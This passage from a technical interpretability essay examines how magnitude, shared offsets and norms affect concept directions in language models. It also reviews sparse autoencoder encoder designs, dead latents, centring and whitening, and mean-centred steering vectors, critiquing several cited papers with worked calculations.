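| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 | 28% |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 | 50% |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 | 56% |
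| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 | 76% |

Restricting the intervention to a range usually did less damage to the other concepts than always setting the coordinates to zero, and it also did less damage to the model in general. For AG-News, Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the restriction and to 12.8 without it.

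Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal, which doesn't fit the figures for Llama, though they acknowledge partial overlap as a limitation. Their range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean is wide. If two concepts have bell curves of equal width with means two standard deviations apart, the range of one contains 69% of the other's values. This may be why other concepts still lost 48 to 66 points in Llama.

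The design almost guarantees equal damage to the target concept. A normal distribution has 98.8% of its values within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, so the two interventions are nearly identical on texts about the target. On other texts, the range-based version sets fewer values to zero, so it disturbs the model less. The results therefore show that concepts have different distributions along these coordinates, but not that the model uses different ranges of a coordinate as separate features. A better comparison would set an equal number of values to zero outside the target's range.

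Different ranges on one coordinate also don't imply a shared direction. If sport lies at (3, 1) and business at (1, 3), the two concepts have clearly separate ranges on each coordinate, but their directions are 53 degrees apart. Any difference in direction produces a difference in magnitude on most individual coordinates.

### Does scaling a direction change its meaning?

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) gives a general reason to expect meaning to depend on magnitude. A ReLU neuron is either off or on, and the boundary between the two is a flat surface in the space of its inputs. Many neurons together divide that space into regions called polytopes. Within each region the network applies a single linear map plus a constant. Scaling a vector can move it into another region, where the network applies a different map and constant.

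Suppose two neurons take only $\alpha$ as input, with outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3\alpha - 12)$. At $\alpha = 2$ the output is (2, 0), and at $\alpha = 6$ it is (6, 6). The input keeps its direction, but the vector passed to the next layer turns by 45 degrees. Without the constant −12, the output would be $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, which has the same direction for every positive $\alpha$.

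Black and colleagues scaled up the activations of one layer in InceptionV1, an image classifier. With enough scaling, the network classified a photo of a cougar as a cheetah. They use this example to argue that the idea of features as directions doesn't specify the range of magnitudes within which a direction keeps its meaning. As they acknowledge, mistakes are unsurprising when activations are far larger than any the network normally produces.

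They predicted that dense clusters of polytope boundaries would mark the limits of that range, but the evidence only partly supported this. Moving from a typical activation vector towards the origin, they found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway. Moving outwards, they found fewer and fewer boundaries, although the predicted class often changed there too. The boundaries therefore seem to mark only the lower limit. They also extracted 64 directions from the layer 4 MLP activations of GPT-2 small, and each mostly had one meaning. This counts against the idea that directions routinely change meaning with magnitude.

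The clusters of activations with similar meanings in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* aren't evidence of bands along a single direction either. The paper clustered full vectors of 3,072 MLP activations from GPT-2 small, and texts with similar meanings can have similar full vectors even if no single direction contains meaningful bands. One reader made this distinction in the discussion of the paper and noted that meaningful clusters along a single direction would be much stronger evidence.

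LayerNorm complicates the argument for transformers. GPT-2 applies it before every MLP, so if a hidden state consists only of $\alpha\varphi$, the MLP gets exactly the same input from $2\varphi$ and $6\varphi$, and increasing $\alpha$ can't cross a boundary. But real states contain many other components, so adding $4\varphi$ changes their direction. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* points out that normalisation preserves the direction of vectors but bends lines and planes. The straight path from $h_\perp + 2\varphi$ to $h_\perp + 6\varphi$ becomes an arc on a sphere, which can cross boundaries.

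Normalisation may still discourage codes that depend on exact magnitudes. In the same discussion, the reader argued that the scaling factor is hard for a model to control because it depends on all the features present. If unrelated features raise a state's norm from 10 to 20, a coefficient of 4 is normalised to the same value that a coefficient of 2 was before. This should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Black and colleagues found that reasonable, but replied that a network can have both and that they had not thought much about LayerNorm.

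### A fixed component preserves the difference

A model can avoid this confusion if its hidden states contain a component of constant size. What follows is a derivation, not a measurement. Let the feature lie along the first axis and let every state have a component of 10 along the second. Coefficients of 2 and 6 give the states (2, 10) and (6, 10), whose angles from the second axis are

$$\arctan(2/10) = 11.3^\circ, \qquad \arctan(6/10) = 31.0^\circ.$$

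Normalisation preserves angles, so the next sublayer receives two different inputs. A neuron can recover the original threshold of 4 by subtracting 0.4 times the fixed component from the coefficient. Before normalisation this gives 2 − 4 = −2 and 6 − 4 = 2. Dividing by the norm shrinks both numbers but can't change their signs, however many other features are present. The three-neuron detector for a middle band works the same way if each of its thresholds is a multiple of the fixed component.

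The size of the fixed component, $c$, determines how much of the difference remains. The last column shows how many times larger the normalised coefficient is at 6 than at 2. This ratio would be 3 without normalisation.

| Fixed component $c$ | Angle at coefficient 2 | Angle at coefficient 6 | Difference | Ratio after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 63.4° | 80.5° | 17.1° | 1.10 |
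| 3.46 | 30.0° | 60.0° | 30.0° | 1.73 |
| 10 | 11.3° | 31.0° | 19.7° | 2.62 |
| 100 | 1.1° | 3.4° | 2.3° | 3.00 |

The angle between the two states is largest when $c = \sqrt{2 \times 6}$. A much larger $c$ leaves the ratio of the coefficients almost unchanged but shrinks both, so weak features may get lost among the others.

In real models, the shared mean vector is often large enough to play this role, and a rogue dimension with a nearly constant value would work even better. Anisotropy makes cosine similarity hard to interpret, but it may therefore help a model use magnitudes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that massive activations stay roughly constant across inputs, which makes them another candidate. But only a few tokens have them, and they are too large to be very useful. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's norm is over 3,000, so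 coefficients of 2 and 6 correspond to angles of 0.04 and 0.11 degrees.

If the other component grows in proportion to the feature, the difference in angle disappears. The states (2, 10) and (6, 30) both lie at 11.3 degrees, so no sublayer can distinguish them directly. They differ only in their length in the residual stream, which affects how much later outputs change their direction.

### What narrow norms allow

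A feature could also be encoded in the norm of the whole hidden state. The coefficient of variation (CV) limits how far the norms of two groups can differ. Suppose a share $p$ of the tokens has the feature, and the mean norms of tokens with and without it differ by $\Delta$. The variance between the two groups is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. This can't exceed the total variance of the norms, so with $\mu$ for the overall mean norm,

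$$\frac{\Delta}{\mu} \le \frac{CV}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

A CV of 8%, which is typical of the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, limits the difference in norm between two equally common groups to 16% of the mean. If the mean norm is 50, one group could have norm 46 and the other 54. The limit is 27% for a feature that occurs in 10% of tokens, and about 80% for one that occurs in 1%. A low CV therefore still allows a large difference in norm for a rare feature. In the 1% case, tokens with the feature could have norm 90 while all the others have norm 49.6.

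Even a gap of 16% would separate two common groups perfectly if norms didn't vary within each group. If half the variance came from within the groups, the largest possible gap would fall to 11%. With bell-shaped distributions, a threshold halfway between the means would then misclassify about 16% of tokens. For truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the real separation must be much smaller, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes on the norm alone scored close to chance.

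A narrow spread of norms rules out shells with very different norms. If nine equally common groups had norms that shrank by a factor of 0.4 from one to the next, as the scales do in the toy onion, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the norms would be 169%. If the nine norms were evenly spaced and the CV was 8%, neighbouring groups could differ by only about 3% of the mean norm.

None of these limits applies to feature coefficients. For example, the states (2, 10) and (6, 10) have norms of 10.2 and 11.7. If the two states were equally common, the CV of the norm would be only 6.7%, even though the first coefficient is three times as large in the second state.

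*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports a small CV at each layer and infers that hidden states differ mainly in direction. This is right for whole states, but those differences in direction include differences in the magnitudes of single features.

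## How do sparse autoencoders handle offset, norm and magnitude?

An SAE encoder gives each entry of its code, called a latent, a score for every hidden state, and then sets most of the scores to zero. In the standard design, the score of latent $i$ is

$$s_i(x) = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i,$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $b_i$ is its bias. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned centre that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. A latent fires if its final value is above zero. The shared mean vector, the norm and the feature coefficient all affect this one score, so a high value can come from any of them.

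### Where a latent fires

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) classifies SAEs by their receptive fields, the regions of activation space in which a latent fires. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a learned threshold. In both, each latent's receptive field is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest scores for each hidden state, so whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores. The paper describes TopK receptive fields as unions of pyramids, which separate concepts by angle.

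A single ReLU latent, like a linear probe with one threshold, can separate two levels on a ray but can't isolate a middle band from the levels above and below it. It also can't isolate an inner shell, because it is active on a half-space, and any half-space that contains a whole sphere also contains part of every larger sphere around it.

Two latents can isolate the middle band together. If one has the score $\alpha - 3$ and the other $5 - \alpha$, they fire together only when $\alpha$ is between 3 and 5. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when such combinations exist in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains it. For a finite sample, one ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the convex hull of the concept's states doesn't overlap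 that of all other states. Several latents that must all fire can isolate the concept if the convex hull of its states contains none of the other states.

The middle band and the inner shell meet the second condition, but the outer shell doesn't. Its convex hull contains the inner shell, so no set of latents firing together can isolate it, though separate latents can each cover part of it.

Isolating the inner shell can take an impractical number of latents. Suppose the two shells have norms of 46 and 54, the widest gap that a CV of 8% allows between equally common groups. A latent that fires on the whole inner shell can exclude only outer states within about 32 degrees of one direction. In two dimensions, six latents are enough to exclude the whole outer shell, but if the shells fill all directions in 100 dimensions, it takes more than $10^{28}$.

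Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on two-dimensional clusters. They measured the match between latents and clusters with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. For a cluster surrounded by others, one ReLU latent reached 0.405 and seven latents together reached 0.887.

In another dataset, Zhang and colleagues took the latents that fired on every training example of a cluster and found the region where all of them fired. For inner clusters, this region contained 92% to 95% of the neighbouring cluster farther out, while for outer clusters it contained only 70% to 73% of the neighbour farther in. So a latent that fires at a small magnitude usually keeps firing at larger ones. They warn that this can look like a hierarchy of concepts when it only reflects the shape of the receptive fields.

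### Magnitude in a TopK code

If a TopK encoder has no biases and its centre is at the origin, doubling a hidden state doubles every score. The ranking doesn't change, so the same latents fire with doubled values. The code still contains the magnitude, but researchers can easily overlook it because they usually interpret a latent from the texts on which it fires most strongly. For example, if texts about sport lie at 2, business at 4 and science at 6 along one direction, the texts they examine will all be about science.

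Biases remove this limitation. If three latents have the scores $1$, $\alpha - 2$ and $2\alpha - 7$, and only the highest is kept, the second latent fires exactly when $\alpha$ is between 3 and 5, so it isolates business. The description of TopK as separating by angle is therefore strictly true only without biases. This may partly explain why, for 12 of 15 concepts in Zhang and colleagues' tests on image and text embeddings, the best match among all latents and combinations of latents in either type of SAE was a single TopK latent.

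Subtracting the centre also changes which features share a direction. If half of the hidden states have a coefficient of 2 along some direction and half have 6, subtracting a centre of 4 gives coefficients of −2 and 2. Two latents with opposite directions can then represent the two levels, even without biases.

### Distances to prototypes

Hindupur and colleagues designed another encoder, SpaDE, for concepts that flat boundaries can't isolate. Each latent has a prototype $p_i$, a point in activation space, and its score depends on the distance to that point:

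$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(v), \qquad v_i = -\lambda \lVert x - p_i \rVert^2.$$

Sparsemax returns the closest vector to $v$ whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and most of these entries are usually zero. The constant $\lambda$ determines how much closer to the state one prototype must be than another for the other's entry to be zero. With prototypes at 2, 4 and 6 on a ray and $\lambda = 1$, a state at 4 gets the code (0, 1, 0) and a state at 3 gets (0.5, 0.5, 0). The middle prototype's latent is active only for states between 2.75 and 5.25.

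Their first experiment used six clusters in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with norms alternating between 1 and 3. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but at most 0.5 for an inner one, while SpaDE reached 1 for both. Flat boundaries don't fully explain the low score, because a half-space can contain the inner cluster and just one of its outer neighbours, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The training must therefore have missed a better solution.

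This experiment also doesn't test features that share a direction, because each cluster has its own angle. TopK should have been able to use those angles to separate all six clusters, but it did somewhat poorly on both kinds.

A second experiment varied the number of dimensions per concept, using five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other three encoders could vary the number of active latents by cluster.

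Hindupur and colleagues then tested SAEs on the activations of trained networks. In two-layer transformers trained on an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE latents matched parts of speech with an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower. They also trained SAEs with 200 latents on activations from DINOv2, an image model, using pictures from ten classes. SpaDE had the best-matching latents for every class and reached an F1 of 1 for four of them: tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump.

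Neither experiment measured whether the classes differ in magnitude. A class can be hard to isolate with a half-space because other classes surround it at other angles, so these results don't establish that the networks contain shells.

The concepts in these tests also exclude one another, since a word has one part of speech and a picture one class. A language model's hidden state combines many features, which prototypes handle poorly. For example, if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are perpendicular unit feature directions, the state $4\varphi + 100\psi$ is at squared distance 10,000 from a prototype at $4\varphi$ but only 16 from one at $100\psi$. The latent with its prototype at $4\varphi$ therefore doesn't fire, although its feature is present at full strength. SpaDE would need a separate prototype for the combination, whereas a ReLU latent along $\varphi$ gives a score of 4 with or without $\psi$.

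### Do real hidden states contain shells?

In the six-cluster experiment, the gap between the two norms was as large as the mean norm, giving a CV of at least 50%. The CV is only about 8% for last prompt tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so shells as distinct as those in the toy data can't be common there. Gemma-2-9B-it has a large enough spread, but that doesn't mean its norms fall into separate groups. Attention sinks have much larger norms than other tokens, but they also have a distinct direction, so a half-space can isolate them.

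The centred states that an SAE scores can vary more in length than the full states. If a constant offset accounts for 60% of the average squared norm, a coefficient of variation of 8% in the full norms corresponds to about 20% in the distances from the centre. Even a very narrow range of norms would not rule out bands in the coefficient of a single feature.

Variation in magnitude can simplify what an SAE learns. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on toy features that occupy several dimensions. SAEs could keep lowering their loss by dividing the surface among more latents when all points lay on a sphere of radius 1, but adding latents soon stopped reducing the loss when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2.

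One reason may be that each latent fires on a half-space. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires, so latents can't divide circles of every radius into the same narrow arcs. Michaud and colleagues give this as a reason SAEs on real models may not waste thousands of latents on one feature, although they don't know whether real features vary in radius. The radius here is the norm of the feature's own component, which the norm of the whole hidden state barely constrains.

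### The shared offset and dead latents

A latent that never fires is called dead, and it wastes a place in the dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that identically configured SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They trace the difference to the shared mean vector $\mu$. Before training, the biases are zero and the score of a latent splits into

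$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{fixed shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varying signal}}.$$

If the shift is strongly negative, no hidden state can raise the score above zero, and if it is strongly positive, the latent fires on every hidden state.

How often this happens follows from the randomness of the starting directions. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts of random unit vectors have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ across latents. The signal of a typical latent has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ across tokens, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. The ratio of the two is

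$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}.$$

In a sample of $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $q$ standard deviations above zero, with $q = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $q$ is 4.26. A ReLU latent is dead if its shift lies more than $q$ signal deviations below zero. The shifts, measured in signal deviations, have a standard deviation of $\gamma$, so

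$$P(\text{dead, ReLU}) = \Phi(-q/\gamma).$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also reach the $k$ highest scores among $n$ latents. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts almost entirely determine the ranking, and the probability becomes

$$P(\text{dead, TopK}) \approx \Phi(t - q/\gamma), \qquad t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n).$$

This ratio measures the same thing as the mean cosine, because Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm to each token before computing $\gamma$, which makes all the norms equal. The mean cosine $C$ is then the offset's share of the squared norm, so $\gamma = \sqrt{C/(1-C)}$. The table uses these formulas with $N$ = 100,000, $k$ = 64 and $n$ = 8,192. The TopK approximation is too rough for the first row.

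| Mean cosine | γ | Dead at the start, ReLU | Dead at the start, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.03% | – |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 8% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.9975 | 20 | 42% | 99% |

An offset like the one Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's middle layers would therefore leave almost all ReLU latents alive. Simon and colleagues report a $\gamma$ below 1 for GPT-2, which implies a mean cosine below 0.5. That is a little lower than Ethayarajh's 0.6, perhaps because of the extra LayerNorm or the choice of layer and text.

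Across 454 model-layer combinations, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead by the ReLU criterion and 0.89 with the share dead by the TopK criterion. The ReLU formula predicts somewhat too many dead latents in some layers because it assumes a normal distribution, while real signals sometimes have rare, very large values that push a latent above zero.

### Why training may not repair it

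An SAE can learn to subtract the offset through $b_{\text{dec}}$, but this can take a very long time. A dead latent receives no gradient, so its weights stay fixed until changes in other parameters reactivate it. Latents that only miss the top $k$ recover fairly quickly, because the active latents shrink during training and the inactive ones can then enter the top $k$. Latents with permanently negative scores can't recover until $b_{\text{dec}}$ moves towards $\mu$.

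In simulations with $\gamma$ of at most 5, the centre covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 training steps. In two million steps, it covered about 90% at $\gamma = 20$ but only 50% to 70% at $\gamma$ of 30 or more, where 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. When Simon and colleagues froze the centre, the latents with negative scores never recovered.

The auxiliary loss AuxK, a common remedy, trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. It didn't noticeably help the autoencoder learn the centre faster. It helped mainly by stopping more latents from dying while the active ones shrank, which makes little difference when most latents were dead from the start.

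Among the real networks, models of proteins, genomes and images tended to have more dead latents than language models did. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents for every language model they tried. Anisotropy in language models therefore doesn't make dead latents inevitable, although a layer with a mean cosine near 1 may need more care.

### Centring and whitening

The simplest remedy is to set $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the centre of the data before training. This removes the fixed shift from the score without losing it, because the decoder adds the same vector back. Centring reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero for ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3.

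Centring also improved what the SAEs learned. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. In synthetic data, centring raised the average cosine similarity between the true features and their closest learned directions from 0.38 to 0.97.

By default, Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, because it worked better than the mean for some models. One reason may be that a single extreme token, such as an attention sink, can pull the mean far from the ordinary tokens but hardly moves the median.

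Normalising each state's length leaves the offset in place, so it does not replace centring. On ESM3, LayerNorm reduced dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than one trained without LayerNorm.

Centring also fails when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 principal components contained 99% of the variance. Only latents aligned with these components could reach the top $k$, so 73% were still dead at the start after centring. Whitening solves this by dividing each component by its standard deviation:

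$$x' = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - \mu),$$

where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ contains their variances. It removed all the remaining dead latents in Evo1 and the other affected layers. Simon and colleagues recommend it when a layer's effective rank, measured after LayerNorm, is below about 2% of its dimension. They also cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that whitening improved SAE features on a standard benchmark.

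Centring is a safer default than whitening. Whitening changes the angles between features, and it makes a direction with hardly any variance count as much in the reconstruction error as the direction with the most. If the low-variance direction contains mostly noise, the SAE has to reconstruct that noise.

### Scoring by cosine

Even a centred encoder multiplies every score by the length of the centred state, $x_c = x - b_{\text{dec}}$, apart from the bias. Naihin and Stambler consider this a mistake for models that rescale hidden states before reading them, and cite their result that swapping directions had 219 times the effect of swapping norms. Their alternative is the score

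$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_i,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned. With $a = 1$ it is an ordinary dot product up to a constant factor, and with $a = 0$ it depends only on the angle. Compare a state of length 10 and cosine 0.5 with one of length 1,000 and cosine 0.05. Leaving out constants, the dot product gives them 5 and 50, but with $a = 0.26$ they get 0.91 and 0.30, so the better-aligned state now has the higher score.

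The main experiment trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. All the SAEs used BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, here an average of 80 per token. One cosine version had a single exponent for all latents, and another gave each latent its own. The researchers tested how well the single best latent could classify texts in eight datasets.

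| Encoder | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | Learned $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.770 | 0.667 | – |
| Cosine, one exponent | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.26 |
| Cosine, exponent per latent | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.08 on average |

The accuracies are averages over three training runs. Both cosine versions beat the standard encoder by far more than the variation between runs, but the difference between the two cosine versions is within that variation. The gains were largest for identifying languages and programming languages, but individual latents were no easier to interpret. For each encoder, a language model could describe 19% to 21% of the latents well enough to predict where they fire.

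The exponent $a$ started at zero and rose during training, although Naihin and Stambler say that training drives it towards zero. In layer 27, the average exponent per latent rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. No latent's exponent exceeded 0.5, but starting some runs at $a = 1$ would be a better test of whether training moves $a$ away from the dot product.

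The decoder can only rebuild long vectors if the code's entries are large enough. When the encoder used cosine similarity without a learned scale, the entries were too small, so 97% of latents died.

### Missing features or a different reading?

Naihin and Stambler argue that the standard SAE fails to learn many meaningful features because it learns norm detectors instead. They matched latents between the standard and cosine dictionaries if their decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7 and their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. This left 55,789 of the 64,450 active standard latents without a match. The quarter of tokens with the longest centred states accounted for 86% of these latents' activations, compared with 57% for the unmatched cosine latents. Restricting both dictionaries to matched latents reduced the accuracy gap between them from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

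Another of their experiments points to a different explanation. They took a standard SAE trained on 50 million tokens and replaced only its scoring formula, without further training. Its accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as the 0.766 of an SAE trained with the cosine score. The new formula can't add directions that the dictionary lacks. At least in this smaller run, most of the gap therefore came from how the encoder scored its directions. (The change is not a free repair, because the variance explained fell from 0.709 to 0.599.)

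The matching rule may also exaggerate how different the dictionaries are, because a latent whose activations follow the norm can fail the correlation test even if the other dictionary contains its direction. In a sample of 1,000 latents, 31% had a counterpart with a similar direction, but only 13% of all active standard latents met both the direction and correlation conditions.

### Extreme tokens

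Many of the norm detectors could be firing on attention sinks. Naihin and Stambler don't report excluding first tokens or other sinks, and one of their figures suggests that such tokens were present. The unmatched standard latents fired on tokens with an average norm of 9,689, 48 times the average for all sampled tokens.

By a rough calculation, seven such tokens could account for all 163,840 scores kept from a batch of 2,048 tokens. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of about ±0.016, so an untrained latent would score about ±156 on an extreme token of norm 10,000. A well-aligned latent, with a cosine of 0.5, would score only 50 on an ordinary token of norm 100. About 24,500 latents would score above 50 on each extreme token.

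The reported reconstruction failure is hard to interpret for a related reason. On the quarter of tokens with the longest centred states, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long, and its variance-explained score was −184. The cosine versions scored 0.33 and 0.25. An independently trained SAE failed similarly to the standard one, scoring −136. But the standard SAE's overall score was 0.77, which means its average squared error was 0.23 times the overall variance, and at most 0.92 times in any quarter of the tokens. Both of its scores can be right for the same set of tokens only if the variance within the longest quarter was less than 0.5% of the overall variance. That seems very unlikely for a group that includes extreme tokens, so the two scores probably come from different samples or calculations.

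Competition between tokens can't explain the whole advantage. When an SAE chooses the top latents separately for each token, the token's norm scales all its scores equally, so it doesn't change their order except through the biases. Yet with this selection rule and 50 million training tokens, the cosine score still raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802. Extreme tokens could also affect training through their very large reconstruction errors. The clearest test would be to retrain the standard SAE without those tokens.

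The baseline accuracy also varies across three of the paper's tables, which give 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 for what appears to be the same standard BatchTopK SAE with 50 million tokens. The cosine version scores 7 to 12 percentage points higher in all three, so the sign of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

This is a workshop paper, and its largest experiment covers only one layer of one model. The gain was just 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B and disappeared in deep layers of three models with LayerNorm, though the LayerNorm tests used only 5 million tokens.

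### When the norm contains information

Sentiment is the only dataset where the standard SAE beat the cosine version with separate exponents, though the results for other versions complicate this. The last row below shows a variant that removes the norm from the code entirely and multiplies the finished reconstruction by the norm. Each value comes from a single training run.

| Encoder | Exponent $a$ | Sentiment accuracy |
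|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 in effect | 0.915 |
| Cosine, one exponent | 0.26 | 0.924 |
| Cosine, exponent per latent | 0.08 on average | 0.880 |
| Norm outside the code | 0 | 0.795 |

The sentiment results don't clearly support the standard score, because the best one came from an encoder that uses some of the norm. Among the three alternatives, accuracy fell as the code contained less of the norm. This doesn't imply that the norm itself encodes sentiment, since Aparin and Gaintseva's linear probes worked equally well on raw and normalised states. A single latent contains much less information than the whole state, which the probes use, so its accuracy may depend more on the size of its activation.

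Cosine scoring nearly preserves the ratios of feature coefficients when the feature is a small part of the centred state, so it doesn't always erase them. It is more likely to do so when a feature makes up most of the centred state, because the SAE subtracts the shared offset before normalising, whereas the model rescales the full hidden state, including the offset.

The model can distinguish the states (2, 10) and (6, 10) from the earlier example because the offset in the second entry gives them different directions. If most tokens lack the feature, the centre is at (0, 10). Centring then turns the states into (2, 0) and (6, 0), which both have a cosine of 1 with the feature, so an encoder with $a = 0$ can't distinguish them. With $a = 0.26$, the second state's score is 1.33 times the first's, compared with 3 times for the dot product.

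The SAE would avoid this loss if it first rescaled the full state to length 1 and then subtracted the centre. RMSNorm does the same rescaling, up to a constant and the learned gains. The two coefficients would then be 0.196 and 0.514, so an ordinary dot product would keep the factor of 2.62 available to the model, and extreme tokens would no longer get high scores just for being long.

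## What follows for comparing and steering along directions?

Researchers usually get a concept's direction by averaging hidden states, and every such average contains the shared mean vector. Suppose this vector is $m$, with length 40. French texts have the average hidden state $m + 10a$ and Python programs have $m + 10b$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to $m$. The cosine similarity of the two averages is

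$$\frac{40^2}{40^2 + 10^2} = 0.94,$$

although their deviations from the mean are perpendicular. If $b$ were the exact opposite of $a$, the similarity would still be 0.88.

The usual remedy is to subtract one class's average from the other's. This leaves $10a - 10b$, so $m$ cancels whatever its length. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, averaged hidden states for the same questions, once with and once without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. When they added the difference between the two averages to the last token's hidden state, the model reasoned step by step without the instruction. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

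The offset cancels only if it is the same in both classes. For example, some rogue dimensions have unusual values on full stops. If more texts in one class end with a full stop, the difference of means will reflect punctuation as well as the concept.

The cosine between two concept directions also depends on the baseline subtracted from each class average, so it means little unless the baseline is known. Suppose the averages for French, German and English deviate from $m$ by perpendicular vectors of length 10. Then "French minus English" and "German minus English" have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain the English deviation. If the mean of all $K$ such classes is subtracted instead, any two centred averages have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.5 for three classes and always −1 for two.

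### Mean-centred steering vectors

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs, usually by adding a vector. Many target behaviours, such as writing fantasy stories, have no obvious opposite to subtract. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, therefore subtracted the average over general training text. They wrote each hidden state in the target dataset as

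$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i,$$

where $f$ is the behaviour's direction, $b$ is the shared offset and $v_i$ is everything specific to one text. Averaging removes the $v_i$ if they are independent with mean zero, which leaves $\alpha f + b$. Subtracting the training average, which is approximately $b$, leaves the behaviour.

They checked each vector by finding the vocabulary tokens that had the largest dot products with it. In GPT-2 XL, the uncentred vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science fiction vector gave "interstellar".

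An uncentred vector is also worse for steering. Take a hidden state with an offset of 40 and perpendicular content of length 30. Adding the centred vector $5f$ barely changes its norm. The uncentred vector adds another offset of 40 along with $5f$, which raises the norm from 50 to 86. After RMSNorm, the other content therefore shrinks from 0.60 of the total length to 0.35, and the behaviour component is only 0.06 of it, compared with 0.10 for the centred vector.

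Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-J with vectors that trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, mostly because the model got better at naming capitals and translating English to French. Centring did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it helped. The size of the offset therefore explains at most part of the improvement.

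### The causal inner product

Centring removes the offset but leaves uneven variance, which also distorts angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed measuring angles between concepts with a different inner product, based on the model's output embeddings. As Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, describe it, this causal inner product is

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \gamma_w \gamma_w^\top,$$

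where $\gamma_w$ is the output embedding of token $w$ and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. It makes concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, perpendicular to each other.

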